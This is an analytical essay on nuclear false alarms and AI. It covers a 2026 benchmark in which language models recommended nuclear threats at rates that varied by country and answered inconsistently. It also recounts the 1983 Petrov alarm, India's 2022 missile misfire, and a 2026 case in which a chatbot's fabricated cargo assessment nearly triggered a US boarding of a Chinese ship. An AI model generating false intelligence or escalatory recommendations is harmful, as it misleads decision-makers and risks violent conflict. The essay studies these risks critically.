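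Language models may be risky advisers in a nuclear crisis because their recommendations can vary with the country they advise. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 76 crises, and put different real countries in the same role. The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 9.6 per cent of answers when they advised the United States, 16.9 per cent for Russia and 31.1 per cent for North Korea. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats rather than use. Some of the variation may reflect real differences in policy between the countries, and Jensen and colleagues had no expert answers to compare with the models'.

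The models were also inconsistent. Each received every question five times, with the options in a different order, and gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options, but an officer with only a few minutes would probably ask once and not see the variation.

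## False warnings in 1983, 2022 and 2026

Governments buy more sensors and faster analysis partly to avoid mistaking something harmless for an attack. Three errors help test whether this works. The only false missile warning among them came in 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist. In 2022 India accidentally fired a real missile into Pakistan. In 2026 an American analyst using a chatbot produced a false intelligence report about a Chinese ship.

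### The Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker south of Moscow that monitored the Soviet Union's warning satellites. The military had accepted the system for service only nine months earlier.

The computer reported one American launch, then four more, and changed its message from "launch" to "missile strike". It rated the reliability of the alert as "highest", Petrov recalled in BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*. His crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but the operators watching the satellite's pictures saw no missiles. Petrov judged the alarm false less than five minutes after it began, according to Forden, Podvig and Postol's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2001).

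He also doubted the warning because he thought a surprise attack unlikely even in that tense year, did not believe anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and knew that the new system had flaws. He was still unsure, and later put the odds at 50-50. He felt relief only 23 minutes later. Soviet radars would probably have detected real warheads several minutes before then.

A military inquiry reportedly found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, suggest how this happened. To prevent false alarms, designers had the satellite watch the American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the sunlight reflected from clouds. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite lined up, and high clouds over Montana may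 have reflected sunlight directly at the satellite, causing the alarm. Forden and colleagues call this a guess, but it fits with the fact that the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite the following year to watch the same fields from a different angle.

Accounts differ mainly on how close the 1983 alarm came to starting a war. In the BBC's version, Petrov kept it from his superiors, who would almost certainly have retaliated. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, calls the danger "somewhat exaggerated". The computer had apparently sent the alarm automatically up the whole chain of command to the General Staff before Petrov reported that it was false. Even if the generals had believed the alarm, the next step would have been a "preliminary command", which needed the political leaders' approval and only made it possible to transmit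 a launch order. Soviet procedure was then to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

Podvig's account is more convincing because it explains how the system worked, while the popular version assumes a launch-on-warning policy that the Soviet Union did not have. But very few documents about such incidents are public, and Podvig accepts that Soviet leaders could technically have launched on warning. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, thinks they might have launched by mistake if the system had mistaken the clouds for hundreds of missile launches instead of five.

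### India's accidental launch of March 2022

On the evening of 9 March 2022, India launched an unarmed missile into Pakistan during what it called routine maintenance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* calls this almost certainly the first accidental missile launch by one nuclear-armed state at another. The missile, reportedly a BrahMos, damaged civilian property but killed nobody, according to Gluck's *India Accidentally Fires Unarmed Missile into Pakistan* (2022).

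Pakistan's air force said it had followed the missile from Sirsa, in northern India, to Mian Channu, 124 kilometres inside Pakistan. The flight took 406 seconds, 224 of them in Pakistani airspace, according to The Caravan's *Playing with Fire*. The missile first flew south-west, and Pakistan says it was heading for an Indian firing range. It then turned towards Pakistan while still over India, so it may have looked like a threat for little more than the last 224 seconds. If assessment took one minute and sending an order took two, as in the earlier example for New Delhi, leaders would have had 44 of those seconds to decide.

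Pakistan's claim to have tracked the whole flight is plausible because the missile flew high. The War Zone's *India admits it accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan* gives an altitude of 40,000 feet, or about 12 kilometres, and a top speed of three times the speed of sound. A radar on a 10-metre mast could in principle detect a missile at that height from about 470 kilometres away, compared with about 40 kilometres for a missile at 50 metres.

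The radar data were apparently correct, but only India could explain whether the missile carried a warhead and why it was launched. Pakistan's military described the flight at a news conference on 10 March, and senior officers thought that an Indian test had gone astray. India admitted the launch only about 48 hours after it happened, according to The Express Tribune's *India’s ‘errant’ missile and Aman Ki Asha*, and blamed a technical malfunction. India could have called immediately to say that the missile was unarmed, though in a crisis Pakistani officers might not have believed it.

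Nobody stopped the missile, and much about the launch remains in dispute. *The missile incident and Indian misinformation*, from the Pakistani think tank CASS, rejects an Indian press report that the missile came from a secret base rather than Sirsa. The Express Tribune's *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan* argues that someone must have programmed the turn or ordered it during the flight. It also criticises India's air force for dismissing officers without the usual formal notice. The air force said that giving notice would have exposed secrets. Without a public inquiry, outsiders cannot tell how far equipment or people were to blame. India's government told a court that the misfire could have led to a "warlike situation", according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*.

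### The Chinese ship report of spring 2026

On 18 September 2026, CNN revealed an American intelligence error from that spring, during the war with Iran. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) describe a false report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to intercept the ship.

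Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which made it look like conventional analysis. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials checked the report, found the error and called off the operation.

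This was an intelligence error, not a missile warning. No sensor had indicated an attack, and the supposed cargo was components rather than finished weapons. CNN's sources did not say how long the false report circulated, but organising a boarding takes much longer than a missile flight. Officials therefore probably had time to check the claim earlier but did not.

CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not comment. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) notes that the chatbot could have been a commercial or a government product. One of the sources said the report "almost started a war", and Biddle's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026) goes further, saying the incident could have led to human extinction. These claims are commentary. A boarding could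 have led to fighting, but China might instead have responded with a protest, and there is no public evidence that either government was preparing for war.

The error resembles one that Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general, had warned about, in which AI-written analysis reaches decision-makers who do not know its origin. The official format of KGB reports for RYaN had similarly obscured the weakness of their sources. According to Schuler, American military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures and have no common standard for verifying the results. CNN's sources said that similar errors had occurred elsewhere and that pressure to work faster could lead analysts to accept a chatbot's conclusions without checking them.

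### Why the same alarm is more convincing in a crisis

An alarm cannot be judged from the quality of the warning system alone, because its meaning also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. Let *p* be the chance of an attack that day before any alarm, *d* the share of attacks the system detects and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack. After an alarm, the chance of an attack is

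*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose an early-warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. On a calm day, the chance of an attack might be 1 in 100,000. Over ten million such days, there would be about 100 attacks, and the system would detect about 99 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 1 per cent of its alarms would therefore signal a real attack.

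In a crisis, leaders might put the chance of an attack on a given day at 1 in 100. Over 10,000 such days, the same equipment would detect 99 of 100 attacks and raise about ten false alarms. An alarm would then mean about a 91 per cent chance of an attack.

First-strike fear makes a false alarm more persuasive by raising *p*. Petrov already believed that a surprise attack was unlikely. An officer who had accepted the KGB's warnings about American plans could reasonably have looked at the same screen and concluded that the attack was real. India's stray missile crossed the border in a quiet period. Pakistani officers would have had much more reason to read it as an attack during the fighting of May 2025.

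Better surveillance of the opponent adds to this danger. In the earlier model, Blue strikes when it puts the chance of an attack above 0.8, but this threshold falls to 0.3 once Blue can find more of Red's launchers. With this warning system, an alarm would raise Blue's estimate above 0.8 only if its leaders had already put the chance at about 1 in 250 or higher. It would raise the estimate above 0.3 if they had put the chance at about 1 in 2,300 or higher. These figures are only a rough guide, because launching on warning has different losses from striking first, but they illustrate how a state that improves its ability to attack can become more likely to act on its own false alarms.

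If false alarms occur once every 1,000 days on average, a 30-day crisis has only about a 3 per cent chance of including one. The real figure could be higher, because crises bring more military flights, exercises and jamming, which can produce misleading sensor readings.

### Automation bias and the shortage of attack data

Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated aid over other evidence, makes these errors harder to catch. In 1983 the Soviet system showed Petrov that the alert had passed 28 or 29 separate checks, and rules required him to rely on the computer's output. He became suspicious partly because the alert looked too clear.

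Podvig notes that Soviet operators generally regarded their warning systems as unreliable. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction automatically ordered about 30 missile command centres to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, because the others recognised the order as a mistake. This scepticism came from experience with bad equipment. Officers with a much better system may go a whole career without seeing a serious false alarm, so they have less reason to doubt the first one they see.

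The lack of data on real attacks also makes warning software hard to test. Test launches show what a missile's exhaust looks like, but not what sensors would record if hundreds of missiles rose at once while an enemy jammed radars and attacked satellites. As a result, nobody can confirm a claim that a system would detect 99 per cent of attacks.

Training data can also lack unusual natural events. Forden suggests that the alignment of September 1983 may have been the first since the Soviet satellites entered service. If so, a program trained on the previous nine months of data would have had no example of it.

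A low false-alarm rate is hard to prove for the same reason. A system has to run for about 3,000 days, or eight years, without a false alarm before its operators can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one day in 1,000. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 this way would take more than 800 years. Developers can test software faster on old recordings, but only against conditions the recordings include.

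### Could better AI prevent false alarms?

Developers have far more data on harmless events than on attacks. Forden and colleagues write that by 2000 Russia had collected more than 15 years of satellite data on natural phenomena, which could help it design better warning systems. Software can use such records to learn what sunlight, fires and weather look like. Agahi suggests that AI could also compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. In 1983 such a program might have detected that the bright spots did not climb and accelerate as missiles do. If it had run in seconds, it could also have saved most of the five minutes Petrov took.

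This is a good argument for using AI to filter alarms, but better filtering has the side effect of making each remaining alarm more likely to be real. The table shows how likely if AI makes false alarms 100 times rarer and the system still detects 99 per cent of attacks.

| False alarms | Calm day (1 in 100,000) | Crisis (1 in 100) |
|---|---|---|
| One day in 1,000 | 1% | 91% |
| One day in 100,000 | 50% | 99.9% |

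Leaders would face far fewer false alarms and be safer overall, but each remaining false alarm would be much harder to dismiss. The improvement also depends on the accuracy of the estimate behind it. If the software has a weakness its developers have not found, leaders may be 99.9 per cent sure of an attack when they should be much less certain.

Filtering would have helped less in the other two cases. In 2022, better software could not have shown Pakistan why India had launched a missile, and in 2026 the AI itself produced the error.

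### What independent sensors add

A second sensor that works in a different way can expose an error in the first. On 9 November 1979 American command centres received warning of a massive Soviet attack because someone had mistakenly loaded a realistic training tape into the warning computer. The tape simulated 2,200 missiles, according to the Arms Control Association. Forden writes that at least ten fighters took off, along with the president's emergency command plane, though the president was not aboard. Within minutes, officers checked the original satellite data and the warning radars, found no missiles and cancelled the alert. Unlike Petrov, they would not have spotted the error from the number of missiles, because the tape showed the kind of large attack they expected.

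In the crisis example, the chance of an attack after one alarm is 91 per cent. If a second, independent sensor of the same quality should have detected an attack but reports nothing, the chance falls to about 9 per cent. Most leaders could not correct their estimate that much by reasoning about the first alarm.

The second sensor must not share the first one's weakness. The satellite that the Soviet Union apparently added in 1984 met this condition because sunlight could not produce the same reflection from both angles at once. RAND describes a hypothetical case in which Russia loses such a satellite, leaving only one other able to see the northern United States. From that satellite's data alone, Russia cannot immediately tell whether flares near the missile fields are launches, fires or sunlight on clouds. In the Chinese ship case, a second chatbot using the same intelligence would have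 added little. Checking the original manifest or a separate source on the cargo would have been more useful.

Confirmation also takes time. A satellite can detect an intercontinental missile soon after launch, but by Forden and colleagues' figures, Soviet radars could confirm it only about 15 minutes before impact. Waiting for radar confirmation would have used up half of the 30 minutes Soviet leaders had. Missiles fired between India and Pakistan can arrive in as little as five minutes, which leaves almost no time for confirmation.

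A state that does not plan to launch on warning can wait longer before responding. Podvig thinks this policy was perhaps the most important reason Soviet false alarms were less dangerous than they seemed. Since 2020, Russia's published nuclear policy has listed "reliable data" on a ballistic missile attack as grounds for nuclear use. Podvig thinks Russia's actual procedures have probably changed little, and that the wording may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain.
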